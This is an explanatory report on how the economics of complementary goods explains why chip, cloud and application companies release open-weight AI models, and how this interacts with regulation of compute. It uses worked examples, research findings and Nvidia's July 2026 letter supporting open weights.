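# How the economics of complementary goods shapes support for open AI models and control over computing power

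## The layers of the AI industry and what open weights are

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training and determine how it responds to what a user types. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and charge for access. Others post them online, where anyone can download them for free.

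The economics of complementary goods offers one explanation for why companies give away the weights of their models. People use models together with chips, data centres and applications, and a company that earns its money from one of these can gain when the others become cheaper. The same companies have a stake in regulation, because governments have begun to control who can get the most powerful chips.

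### One request, four layers

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, to find a bug, and picks Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. Cursor is the application, the layer that users see. It gathers the relevant files, adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model. Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp are also in this layer, though Meta charges advertisers rather than users. Morph's *Cursor Pricing & Cursor Model Pricing* (2026) lists Cursor's paid plans in October 2026 at $8 to $200 a month, with Claude available from the $30 plan up. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, customers pay the model's list price on top of the subscription, starting with the first request and using prepaid credit.

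That list price is what companies in the model layer charge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google bill by the token, a fragment of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's published price for Claude Opus 5.5 is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking such bills. If Cursor sends the model 50,000 tokens of code and gets 2,000 tokens back, the input costs 20 cents and the output costs 4 cents.

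Producing the answer, which engineers call inference to distinguish it from training, happens in a data centre, often one owned by a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Cloud companies rent machine time to model developers and other customers, and they also resell models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, customers could buy it from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* noted. The machines run on specialised chips. Nvidia and AMD design these chips and earn their money by selling them, mostly to companies that build data centres, while the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. So some of the programmer's 24 cents pays for machine time, and some of that pays for chips. Chips and machine time together are usually called compute.

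Others divide the industry into five layers. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), include training data as a layer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, leaves out data and puts energy at the bottom of his "five-layer cake", according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. Four layers are enough to examine who gains from free models, because data can be counted as a cost of making a model and energy as a cost of running a data centre.

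A bigger complication is that many companies work in several layers at once. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, sorted the 20 largest AI firms into the BIS's five layers. They found from business descriptions in annual filings that the listed American giants each worked in about two layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Alphabet, Google's parent, sells applications, models and cloud services and designs its own chips. By contrast, TSMC supplies little besides chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell models and applications but hardly any compute. A price cut that helps one part of Alphabet may hurt another, so it is much harder to say what Alphabet should want from the other layers than what a specialist like TSMC should.

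### Complements, substitutes and Joel Spolsky's argument

Flights to Miami and hotel rooms in Miami are complements because when flights get cheaper, more people travel and book rooms. Chicken and beef are substitutes because when beef gets more expensive, some shoppers buy chicken instead. Both examples come from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, on his site Joel on Software. In AI, Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are substitutes for most buyers, while Claude and Nvidia's chips are complements. If Anthropic halved its prices, programmers would send more requests, and somebody would have to buy more chips to answer them.

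Spolsky wanted to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write software and give it away. Demand for a product rises when the price of its complements falls, so a company wants those complements to be as cheap as possible. The lowest price that sellers can sustain is the commodity price, which emerges when many competitors offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart. Spolsky therefore concluded, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

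IBM did this with its personal computer. It used off-the-shelf parts and published a manual on how they fitted together, so any manufacturer could make memory cards, hard drives or graphics cards for the machine. Many did, and the cheap add-ins increased demand for PCs. Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, made a similar move one layer up. It deliberately didn't grant IBM an exclusive licence to DOS, so it could license the same software to Compaq and the hundreds of other firms that had cloned the IBM PC. PCs became a commodity with very thin margins, and nearly all of them needed an operating system from Microsoft.

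The cloners had worked from IBM's own manual, so the openness that lowered the price of add-ins also lowered the price of the computers IBM was selling. IBM later tried to regain control with a patented connection standard and failed, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recounts in *Laws of Tech*, a catalog of cases that fit Spolsky's pattern. Gwern also quotes David Bradley, an engineer on the PC team, who remembered that IBM published the interfaces because even a company its size could not develop all the hardware and software by itself. The openness may therefore have started as a way to make up for a shortage of engineers rather than as a strategy against the makers of add-ins.

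Spolsky admits that some cases fit the theory badly. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, which fits, but he grants that its management may have just gone along with what its developers wanted. Sun Microsystems sold hardware, yet it promoted Java, a system that lets the same program run on any company's hardware. Spolsky attributes this to Sun's hatred of Microsoft. So the principle identifies what would be profitable, but a company may still do something else.

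Software companies can easily make hardware interchangeable, but hardware companies have a much harder time doing the same to software. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and everything worked, whereas leaving Microsoft Office was painful even when the alternative was free. Inside Cursor, AI models look more like hard drives than like Office. Cursor's plans for teams and businesses include a router that picks a model for each request, from Cursor's own models and those of other companies. But this is only one kind of application, and a company that has built its procedures around the quirks of one model may find switching harder.

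### Where the idea came from, and where others took it

The idea is older than Spolsky's essay. In *Information Rules*, a business strategy book published in November 1998 and usually dated 1999, Shapiro and Varian write of Microsoft and Intel that each company's task was "to commoditize complementary products without eroding the value of its own core strengths." Each gained from having several suppliers of its partner's part of the computer and no strong rival for its own. Varian's lecture slides from spring 1998, *The Information Economy*, state the strategy briefly as "Microsoft: commoditize PCs".

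The underlying economics goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to firms that make brass. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, uses the case to explain the tension between sellers of complements. If the copper seller cuts its price, brass makers buy more zinc, but the copper seller gets none of the extra zinc profit, so it keeps its price higher than is best for the two sellers together. Each seller always benefits when the other cuts its price, and Varian lists five ways to bring about such a cut. The two firms can merge, share revenue under a formula, or agree to cut prices together. One firm can also help the other lower its costs, or stir up competition in the other's market, which is what Varian means by commoditizing.

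Parker and Van Alstyne (2000), in *Information Complements, Substitutes, and Strategic Product Design*, show that a company can raise its own profits by giving away a complement to its product, or lower a competitor's profits by giving away a substitute for theirs. A company might release an AI model for either reason. Tyagi (2025), in *On the commoditization of complementary markets*, studies a monopolist whose complement is sold by two firms with products of different quality. Whether the monopolist gains by commoditizing that market depends on how much buyers differ in how they value quality, and on which production costs fall in the process. Spolsky's rule is therefore a tendency with exceptions, and the size of the gain depends on prices and volumes in each case.

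Gwern's catalog extends the pattern to smartphones, maps and AI. Facebook and Google, which sell advertising, and Nvidia, which sells hardware, have all released large numbers of datasets and trained models. OpenAI, which sells the use of its models, tends to release less. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, was an early funder of a volunteer effort to replicate GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had kept closed. Stability AI commoditized its own product when it paid for the development of the image generator Stable Diffusion and released the weights. It then found little demand for its own hosted service, while specialised competitors and cheap cloud providers prospered using its work.

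Gwern picked these examples because they seemed to fit, so they cannot show how often companies act this way. Gwern also presents commoditizing as an alternative to vertical integration, which means owning every layer, but the biggest AI companies do not seem to choose between the two. Alibaba, for instance, is active across most of the supply chain, according to Frost and colleagues' count, and also gives away its Qwen models.

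### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's products or through a paid interface run by the developer or a cloud partner. Claude is a closed model. The programmer using Cursor sends and receives text, while the weights stay on machines controlled by Anthropic or its partners.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama models made open weights prominent, and Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, names DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as Chinese counterparts with licences close to open-source terms. Llama's licence lets companies build commercial products on the model without paying a fee, but sets some limits.

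Open-source AI is a stricter category than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Weights alone give researchers only a limited ability to study a model, since much of what shapes it is in the training data and code. The Allen Institute for AI publishes data and code along with the weights of its OLMo models. Most companies that call their models open do not, and critics call this "open washing". The missing data and code matter less for the economics than for transparency because, as Foster points out, even partly open resources can cut costs and build skills for the firms that use them.

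When a model's weights are available to everybody, any cloud company can offer the same model, so buyers have little reason to pay one host much more than another. This comes close to Spolsky's definition of a commodity. The price does not fall to zero, because whoever runs the model still has to pay for machine time, and the host or the user has to set it up. But the developer's margin on the model largely disappears, and buyers pay mostly for compute.

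Release is also irreversible. The developer of a closed model can change it overnight, cut off a customer or withdraw it, because every request passes through servers that the developer or a partner controls. Once people have downloaded a set of weights, the copies run on their machines without any connection to the developer. Weights, like the digital information Shapiro and Varian described in the 1990s, can be copied perfectly and sent around the world instantly. The developer can take down the original page or revoke the licence, which may deter a law-abiding company, but it cannot delete the copies. If somebody discovers a dangerous use a month after release, the developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch.

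### Why regulators look at chips

Compute differs from model weights as a target for regulation because chips are physical objects. Customs officers can stop them at a border, inspectors can count them in a building, and nobody can copy one by downloading it. Few firms make them, partly because of the cost structure. Varian noted in 2001 that a chip factory can cost several billion dollars to build and equip, while one more chip from it costs a few dollars. This favours producers with very large volumes. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips for AI, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the South Korean firm SK Hynix is a leading supplier of the memory that goes with them. A stage of supply with so few companies is a compute chokepoint, because a government with authority over one or two of them can decide who gets access. Export limits on chips depend on these chokepoints.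 Other compute controls, such as rules for very large training runs or checks on cloud customers, work because large amounts of compute are hard to hide.

Open weights complicate attempts to control AI through compute, because a group that could never have trained a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may need far fewer chips to run one that somebody else has published. One question is whether business interest or other motives better explain which companies support open release. Another is how governments' attempts to control dangerous capabilities through compute will be affected if the companies that profit from cheap models keep releasing them.

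## When it pays to give a model away

Spolsky's rule identifies companies that might gain from a free model, but it does not show how large the gain is or whether it covers the cost of training the model. Cournot's example of copper and zinc sellers can help with both questions once it has numbers. In the version used here, an AI model and the compute needed to run it replace the two metals, and each has a single seller.

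### Two monopolists and a hundred users

In a simple example, 100 users each need one unit of model and one unit of compute, and neither is useful to them alone. The values they place on the pair are spread evenly from $0 to $100. If the price of the model is m and the price of compute is c, the number of users who buy is Q = 100 − m − c. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither seller has any costs.

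The model seller earns m × (100 − m − c), which is highest when m is half of 100 − c. The compute seller likewise earns the most when c is half of 100 − m. Both conditions hold only when each price is $33.33. A third of the users buy, and each seller earns $1,111. The users' surplus, the difference between what the buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay, is $556.

Now somebody releases an equally good model for free. The compute seller charges $50, sells 50 units and earns $2,500. Compute costs 50% more than before, but users pay $50 for the pair instead of $66.67, and their surplus rises to $1,250. The compute seller would pay up to $1,389 per period to make models free, because its earnings rise from $1,111 to $2,500.

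Most of this gain, $1,111, is profit that the model seller used to earn. The other $278 is new and comes from ending the problem that Cournot described, in which each seller ignores how its own price reduces the other's sales. This split explains why releasing a model can be more profitable than buying a model company. An owner who is earning $1,111 per period will not sell for less, so buying the company would leave the compute seller a gain of at most $278 per period. If the compute seller releases a rival model instead, it pays only for development.

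The effect also works in the other direction. In the formal model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), government subsidies for compute always raise the profit of the company that supplies the AI model, but do not always benefit the firms that build products on it.

### What shrinks the gain

The $1,389 figure depends on assumptions that rarely all hold. The table changes one assumption at a time. "Sponsor" means the company that pays for the free model.

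| Assumption changed | Sponsor's profit before | Sponsor's profit after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,111 | $2,500 | $1,389 |
| Sponsor gets 30% of compute profits | $333 | $750 | $417 |
| Free model is worth $10 less to users than the closed one | $1,111 | $2,025 | $914 |
| Model seller spends all its profit on compute | $2,222 | $2,500 | $278 |
| Competition holds the price of compute at $10 | $450 | $900 | $450 |
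| Competition removes all profit on compute | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The 30% case is an example of free riding. A free model helps every company that sells compute, including those that contributed nothing. Suppose that three firms earn 50%, 30% and 20% of compute profits, that together they still charge the monopoly price, and that developing a free model costs $600 per period. The largest firm would gain $694 from the model, so it would pay for it alone, and the other two would gain the same amount between them without paying. If the model costs $1,000, no firm will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $1,389.

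Software companies have sometimes solved this problem by sharing the cost. *Laws of Tech* quotes the programmer Eric Raymond on Apache, an open-source web server. Each participating company could offer a better server than Microsoft's for far less than it would have cost to build one alone. Digital Equipment Corporation, which made workstations, funded the X Window System in the 1980s and allied itself with many smaller vendors to keep Sun from making its own graphics software the standard. Other companies used existing open software. Amazon's cloud division built a business on engines that it did not own, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes.

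Sharing the cost seems harder with AI models. In the interviews for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), one participant said that each partner's contribution of compute, data and algorithms is hard to measure, which makes it nearly impossible to agree on how to divide profits. Another saw hardly any collaboration between big companies on open models. These are the impressions of individual practitioners, but if they are right, most releases have to benefit a single sponsor enough to justify the whole cost.

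The quality of the free model limits what the closed seller can charge. If users value the free model at $10 less than the closed one, they will pay at most $10 for the closed one. The compute seller then charges $45, sells 45 units and earns $2,025, while the closed seller still earns $450. With a gap of $20, the compute seller earns only $1,600. With a gap of $33.33, the release has no effect, because the closed seller was already charging no more than that. Each equal improvement in the free model adds more to compute profits than the last. Closing the gap from $20 to $10 adds $425, and closing it from $10 to zero adds $475. A sponsor that has started paying for better models therefore has good reason to continue.

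*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight one fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of capability over the sample period. By its estimate, this roughly doubled the competitive pressure on every closed developer. Closed sellers still keep many customers. According to *State of AI* (2026), open-weight models settled at roughly 30% of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to many models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models move with their relative prices and capabilities, as one would expect of substitutes. But *State of AI* also found that developers use both kinds for different tasks, and a free model puts little pressure on the price of a closed one that does a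 different job.

Sponsors also have to consider whether the closed seller is one of their customers. If the closed seller was spending its entire $1,111 profit on compute, for example to train its next model, the compute seller was already earning $2,222 before the release. The free model eliminates that profit and the spending it funded, so the compute seller's gain shrinks to $278. In general, the sponsor's gain falls by a dollar for every dollar the closed seller would have spent on compute. This matters a lot to companies like Nvidia and Amazon, because the developers of closed models are among the biggest buyers of compute.

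If compute is competitive, sellers charge only their costs, which are zero in the example. They make no profit with or without a free model, so it benefits only the users, whose surplus reaches $5,000. If competition is weaker and the price of compute stays at $10, a free model doubles sales from 45 to 90 units and raises compute profits from $450 to $900. So the sponsor needs some lasting advantage in its own layer, but not a monopoly.

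A chip shortage changes who benefits from a free model. Suppose factories can supply only 33.3 units of compute, the quantity sold before the release. When the model becomes free, the compute seller can raise its price to $66.67 and take the entire $1,111 that the model seller used to earn. Users still pay the same total for the model and compute, so they gain nothing, at least until the factories expand.

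### Why leaders keep their models closed

So far the sponsor had no model of its own to sell. Suppose instead that a company earns 30% of compute profits and also owns a model worth $10 more to users than the best free one. If it keeps the model closed, it earns $450 from the model and $607 from compute, or $1,057 in total. If it releases the model, it earns $750, all from compute. Release would become the better choice only if the company earned about 95% of all compute profits.

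These cases can be combined into one condition. Release pays if

s × G > K + L,

where s is the sponsor's share of compute profits and G is the rise in those profits, after subtracting what the displaced model sellers used to spend on compute. K is the cost of making and releasing the model, and L is the profit that the sponsor gives up on its own model. The same condition applies to a company that sells applications, with application profits in place of compute profits. K can be small for a company that needed the model anyway. Meta trained its Llama models partly for use in its own products, so it had already paid most of the cost when it decided whether to publish them.

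L is also small for a company whose model is good but not the best. Suppose all users agree on what each model is worth, and they value the runner-up's at $10 less than the leader's. Whatever price above zero the runner-up charges, the leader can make a better offer. The runner-up therefore can't earn anything by selling access, so it gives up nothing by releasing the weights. Releasing them also caps the leader's price, which benefits any compute business the runner-up owns. Offering a closed model for free could have a similar effect, but customers would have to trust the company not to raise the price later. Publishing the weights avoids this problem because nobody can take them back.

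Data on past releases fit this reasoning. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, examined 86 language models and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model that scored 10 points above the best open model of its time was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to open a model. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, as one would expect if they had more to gain in other layers. The sample is small, and big companies differ from start-ups in many other ways, so the result supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of complements.

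### What the sponsor has to control

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that who profits from an innovation depends on how easily rivals can copy it and who owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to bring it to market. If copying is easy, the owners of scarce complementary assets often earn more than the inventor. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply this argument to AI. They expect that neither patents nor secrecy will keep capable rivals out for long, and that control over complementary assets will decide who dominates. They list six such assets: compute, the capacity to serve models to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate.

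Only some of these are complements that users buy. A company does not sell its safety procedures or its private data, yet either can help it earn more from a model than a rival that downloads the same weights. Teece's argument also applies to L. If competitors will catch up within a year, a company that releases its model gives up at most a year of profits from it. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models might be a single "rogue" technology giant that used openness to undercut the others. They had Meta in mind, but doubted it would keep releasing open models.

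Writing about internet regulation in 2003, Joseph Farrell and Philip Weiser argued that a company that controls a platform will usually welcome competition among makers of complementary products, because cheaper and better complements make the platform more valuable. Two of the exceptions they described matter here. A platform owner may obstruct a complement that could grow into a rival platform, and it may prefer to control a complement that customers can use without the platform. A chip maker that sponsors a free model faces a version of the second problem, because customers can run the weights on a competitor's chips. The sponsor's share, s, therefore depends on how many of the new users buy from the sponsor, which may be fewer than its current market share suggests.

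A company can also open part of what it makes. In *Mixed Source* (2011), Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Gastón Llanes studied a software firm that competes with a free product and decides which of its own modules to open. Users can improve an open module, but anyone can use it without paying. The paper concludes that firms are more likely to open modules that substitute for existing open-source ones than modules that complement them. A firm has less revenue to lose where a free alternative already exists. Google seems to follow this pattern. Habibi describes how it has kept its largest models closed while opening smaller ones, which compete with many free models.

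### Gains that arrive later

In Cournot's example, the sponsor earns more as soon as the model becomes free. A company may also release weights so that it can later use the improvements outsiders make to the technology.

Habibi models this possibility formally. A technology company owns a fraction of the applications that could use a language model. If it keeps its model closed, it can charge the owners of the other applications, but only its own staff improve the model. If it opens the model, it loses the fees, but everybody contributes improvements. A company with few applications prefers the fees, because it has little use for a better model. A company that owns nearly all the applications does not need outside help. The incentive to open is strongest in between, so a graph of openness against the company's share is an upside-down U. Because language models have so many uses, even the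 largest technology companies own only a modest share of the applications, which would put them on the part of the curve where openness can pay.

The argument holds only if outsiders do useful work, and Habibi tested this using the release of Meta's first Llama model in February 2023. He compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with that of about 4,800 contributors to projects unrelated to AI. After the release, the researchers' contributions rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. But their activity had begun to rise before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. When Habibi ended his analysis the day before GPT-4's launch, he still found an increase, though a smaller one. More code on GitHub also doesn't show that Meta's own models improved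 as a result.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure the later gains directly, using 28 months of data on open models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They estimated how openness affects the number of developers who adopt a model, and how adoption affects the quality of the company's next model. Openness raised adoption for most models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and turned negative at a quality score of about 0.43. The median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.58. They suggest this is because the better models need so much compute that few developers can run them locally. An extra hundred developers building on a model was associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the next one, although this estimate rests on only 62 observations.

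From these results, Jamison and Yu infer that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so companies must be counting on later benefits. Among Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, only Qwen showed a statistically significant short-run return. That would fit with Alibaba also selling hosting for Qwen in its own cloud, but the data cannot separate hosting revenue from other benefits.

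The "less than half" figure calls for caution because Jamison and Yu could not observe the cost of openness. They inferred it from companies' choices, assuming that each adopter earns the company 2.5 units of money. They then used the inferred cost to estimate earnings per adopter and got 0.03. When they fed 0.03 back into the first step, the procedure became unstable. The direction of the finding is plausible, since many open models bring in little money at first, but the fraction depends heavily on the starting assumption.

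They also cite a theoretical paper by Leisten (2025) that is closer to Cournot's analysis of complements. In it, a developer gains by opening its model if services such as hosting or business partnerships are profitable enough, and if new applications built on the model increase demand for those services. A company can open its model both to earn hosting revenue now and to use outsiders' improvements later.

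### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Openness also affects which model customers choose next. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies a developer whose only business is selling access to its model. The developer's customer is a deployer, a company like Cursor that adapts the model for its own users.

In the first of two periods, only the original developer's model is available. In the second, a rival offers another model at a low fee. At the start, the original developer chooses a high or low fee per use and a level of openness, η, which covers everything that makes the model easier to adapt, including documentation, tools, licence terms and possibly weights. The deployer then decides how much work to put into its product. Reaching quality Q costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a fixed cost factor, so adaptation gets cheaper as openness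 rises. Usage is proportional to quality, so Q also stands for usage.

The developer's disclosures also help its rival in the second period, because the deployer can reuse some of the published tools and configurations with the rival's model. This makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt by the factor 1 + η. But the deployer has also gained experience with the original model, which makes staying cheaper by the factor 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. If the original developer matches the rival's fee, the deployer stays when kQ is at least η.

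The developer therefore has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to make the deployer stay. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model more and gains enough experience to stay even if the model is fairly open. The table applies the formulas to values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5, c is 1, and openness is at most 1.5.

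| Strategy | Learning (k) | First fee | Openness | Deployer's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | below 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Original |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Original |

Openness thus falls sharply when the customer becomes worth keeping, and rises again when experience alone is almost enough to keep the customer. The table compares markets that differ in how much deployers learn from use, so it is not a prediction that one company will close its model and later reopen it.

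Harvest makes less sense if full openness includes the weights, because other hosts could then run the same model and undercut the high fee. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the developer controls the price of access at every level of openness. They point to Alibaba, which publishes Qwen's weights and charges for hosting the models, but Alibaba's customers can run those weights on another host. The theory therefore fits publishing documentation and tools better than releasing weights.

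It also assumes that the deployer thinks only about the current period and that the two models are about equally capable. A deployer that looked ahead might avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, and a much better rival could win the deployer regardless of experience.

### When the law requires openness

Full openness lowers deployers' cost of adapting a model, but Xu and colleagues find that whether a law requiring it helps them depends on which strategy the developer would otherwise have chosen. A Harvest developer is already fully open, so the law changes nothing. A Defend developer has to open up while its fee stays the same, and total welfare, the sum of all companies' profits and users' surplus, rises.

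Under Dominate, the developer charged a low fee only because it expected to keep the customer. Full openness makes the rival so attractive that the customer will leave anyway, so the developer switches to the high fee. With the values above and k at 0.26, the deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the model has become easier to adapt. Second-period effort rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the rival's model is now cheaper to adapt. Overall, welfare falls by about 3%, the kind of loss that Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap".

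In this example, the trap exists only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, a narrow band at the top of the range that the theory covers. At slightly lower values, a Dominate developer still raises its fee, but the second-period gain outweighs the damage. The trap can also disappear if deployers can reuse their experience with another company's model. Applications that already switch between models, as Cursor does with its router, probably have reusable experience, so the trap seems more likely where a company has built specialised procedures around one model.

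Xu and colleagues find a similar reaction to subsidies for using AI. In some cases, a subsidy leads a Dominate developer to switch to Defend, reduce openness, and raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the deployer pays more per use than it did without one.

A developer may also refuse to open its model and accept the legal consequences. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They start from the EU AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties but does not clearly define how open a model has to be. In their game, a regulator sets a threshold for openness and a penalty for falling short. The penalty can simply be the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt. A "generalist" decides how open to make its general-purpose model, a "specialist" decides how much to invest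 in adapting it, and the two bargain over the revenue.

The generalist meets the threshold only if the penalty exceeds what openness costs it. Qiu and colleagues express the break-even penalty as

p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁).

Here θ is the required openness on a scale from 0 to 1, α₀ is the model's performance before adaptation and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The generalist gives up its share of revenue, δα₁, and pays α₀ to document and release the model, which costs more for a better model. In return it gains reputation worth εα₁ and saves hosting costs of cα₁ (c is the cost of hosting here), because users run the model themselves. These costs and benefits all grow in proportion to θ, so a stricter definition of "open" needs a larger penalty to enforce it.

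If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If threshold and penalty are both too high, the generalist may withdraw the model altogether. Otherwise the effect depends on the model's initial performance. When it is low, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model so much that there is more revenue to share. When it is high, the best a regulator can do is shift income from the generalist to the specialist.

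The two theories point to different mistakes. Xu and colleagues assume that the developer obeys and examine how it changes the fee. Qiu and colleagues let the developer pay the penalty and stay closed, but include no rival developer the specialist could use instead. Neither theory includes a developer that profits from chips, cloud computing or applications. The second theory could cover such a company with a larger ε that includes extra sales of these products as well as reputation. If ε is large enough, the break-even penalty falls below zero and the company opens its model without legal pressure. A rule that favours open models would then reward such companies for what they would have done anyway, while a company that depends on selling its model would bear the full cost of opening it.

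## Why chip makers want free models

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company and earns very little from access to models, so it resembles the compute seller in Cournot's example. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Nvidia also publishes many open-weight models. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it told investors that it had sped up these releases "in support of market development".

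### What open models do for chip sales

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said on an August 2025 earnings call that open models were bringing in large companies, software firms, manufacturers and robotics companies that wanted to build their own systems, according to CIO Dive. Each of them has to buy or rent chips.

A year later, an analyst from the bank UBS asked Huang whether open models were good or bad for Nvidia, since many investors expected them to hurt the closed-model developers that buy so many of its chips. Huang replied in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that both kinds of model were growing fast and that "nearly all open models run on NVIDIA". He thought companies should rent intelligence wherever they can, and encouraged his own employees to do so. But he expected every major company and every country to need AI of its own, which open models had made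 possible.

Nvidia's published figures don't show how much open models add to its sales. The company reports data-centre revenue for two groups of customers. The largest cloud companies bought $49 billion of its products in the quarter to July 2026. Everyone else bought $40 billion, 138% more than a year earlier. The second group includes the start-ups, companies and governments that Huang expects to build on open models, but it also includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which also rent chips to developers of closed models.

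A free model can even reduce demand for chips if it needs less computing per answer. In early 2026, Nvidia reported that hosts such as Baseten and Together AI had cut their costs by up to ten times with open models on its Blackwell chips. If the compute cost per request falls to a tenth, compute revenue rises only if customers send more than ten times as many requests. Investors worried about this in January 2025, when an efficient open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek upset the stock market. Nvidia's sales have kept growing since, and Huang credits AI agents, which by his estimate need 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model directly. But much of that growth came from closed models.

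### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia made its public case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 25 companies, investors and non-profits signed on July 24, 2026. Huang later said in a post for Nvidia that he co-wrote the letter.

Chinese developers were the leading publishers of open-weight models, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just caused anxiety in Silicon Valley by releasing Kimi K3. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models, partly for national security and partly to slow the spread of Chinese ones. The administration was divided. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that some officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models, while the White House adviser David Sacks publicly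 supported open weights.

The signers begin with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many government systems. They argue that America's leadership in AI will depend on how widely the technology spreads through its economy, not on any single frontier model. Open weights help it spread because a start-up, university or public agency can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Organisations can save the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use small, specialised ones for the rest. The signers think this will keep AI affordable as its use grows to billions of everyday tasks, which would also suit a company that sells the hardware for those tasks.

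The signers' second argument is that if many organisations can adapt and run advanced models, there will be more competition among model developers and among suppliers of cloud services, chips and applications. They expect this to lower costs and spread the benefits more widely. The claim about chips is notable because Nvidia, which helped write the letter, has more to lose from competition in chips than anyone else.

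Customers also want control. A company that builds its work around a closed model may become locked in to one provider, or lose what it has built if the provider changes the model. With open weights, it can keep its data on its own machines, test and modify the model, and run it wherever it likes.

On security, the signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as open code lets many programmers find bugs.

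The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Maintainers of an open-source program can publish a fix when somebody finds a flaw, and most users have good reason to install it, but somebody who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install a safer version. The signers also want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That may work for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw after the first incident, but by then it is too late to protect against misuse of weights that people have already downloaded. The letter proposes no test that a model should pass before release and no level of capability at which a developer should withhold a model.

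The signers ask policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Public money for compute would probably buy a lot of Nvidia hardware, directly or through cloud companies. Restrictions would hurt Nvidia. When it agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, the company warned that limits on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin were a risk to its business (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, 2026).

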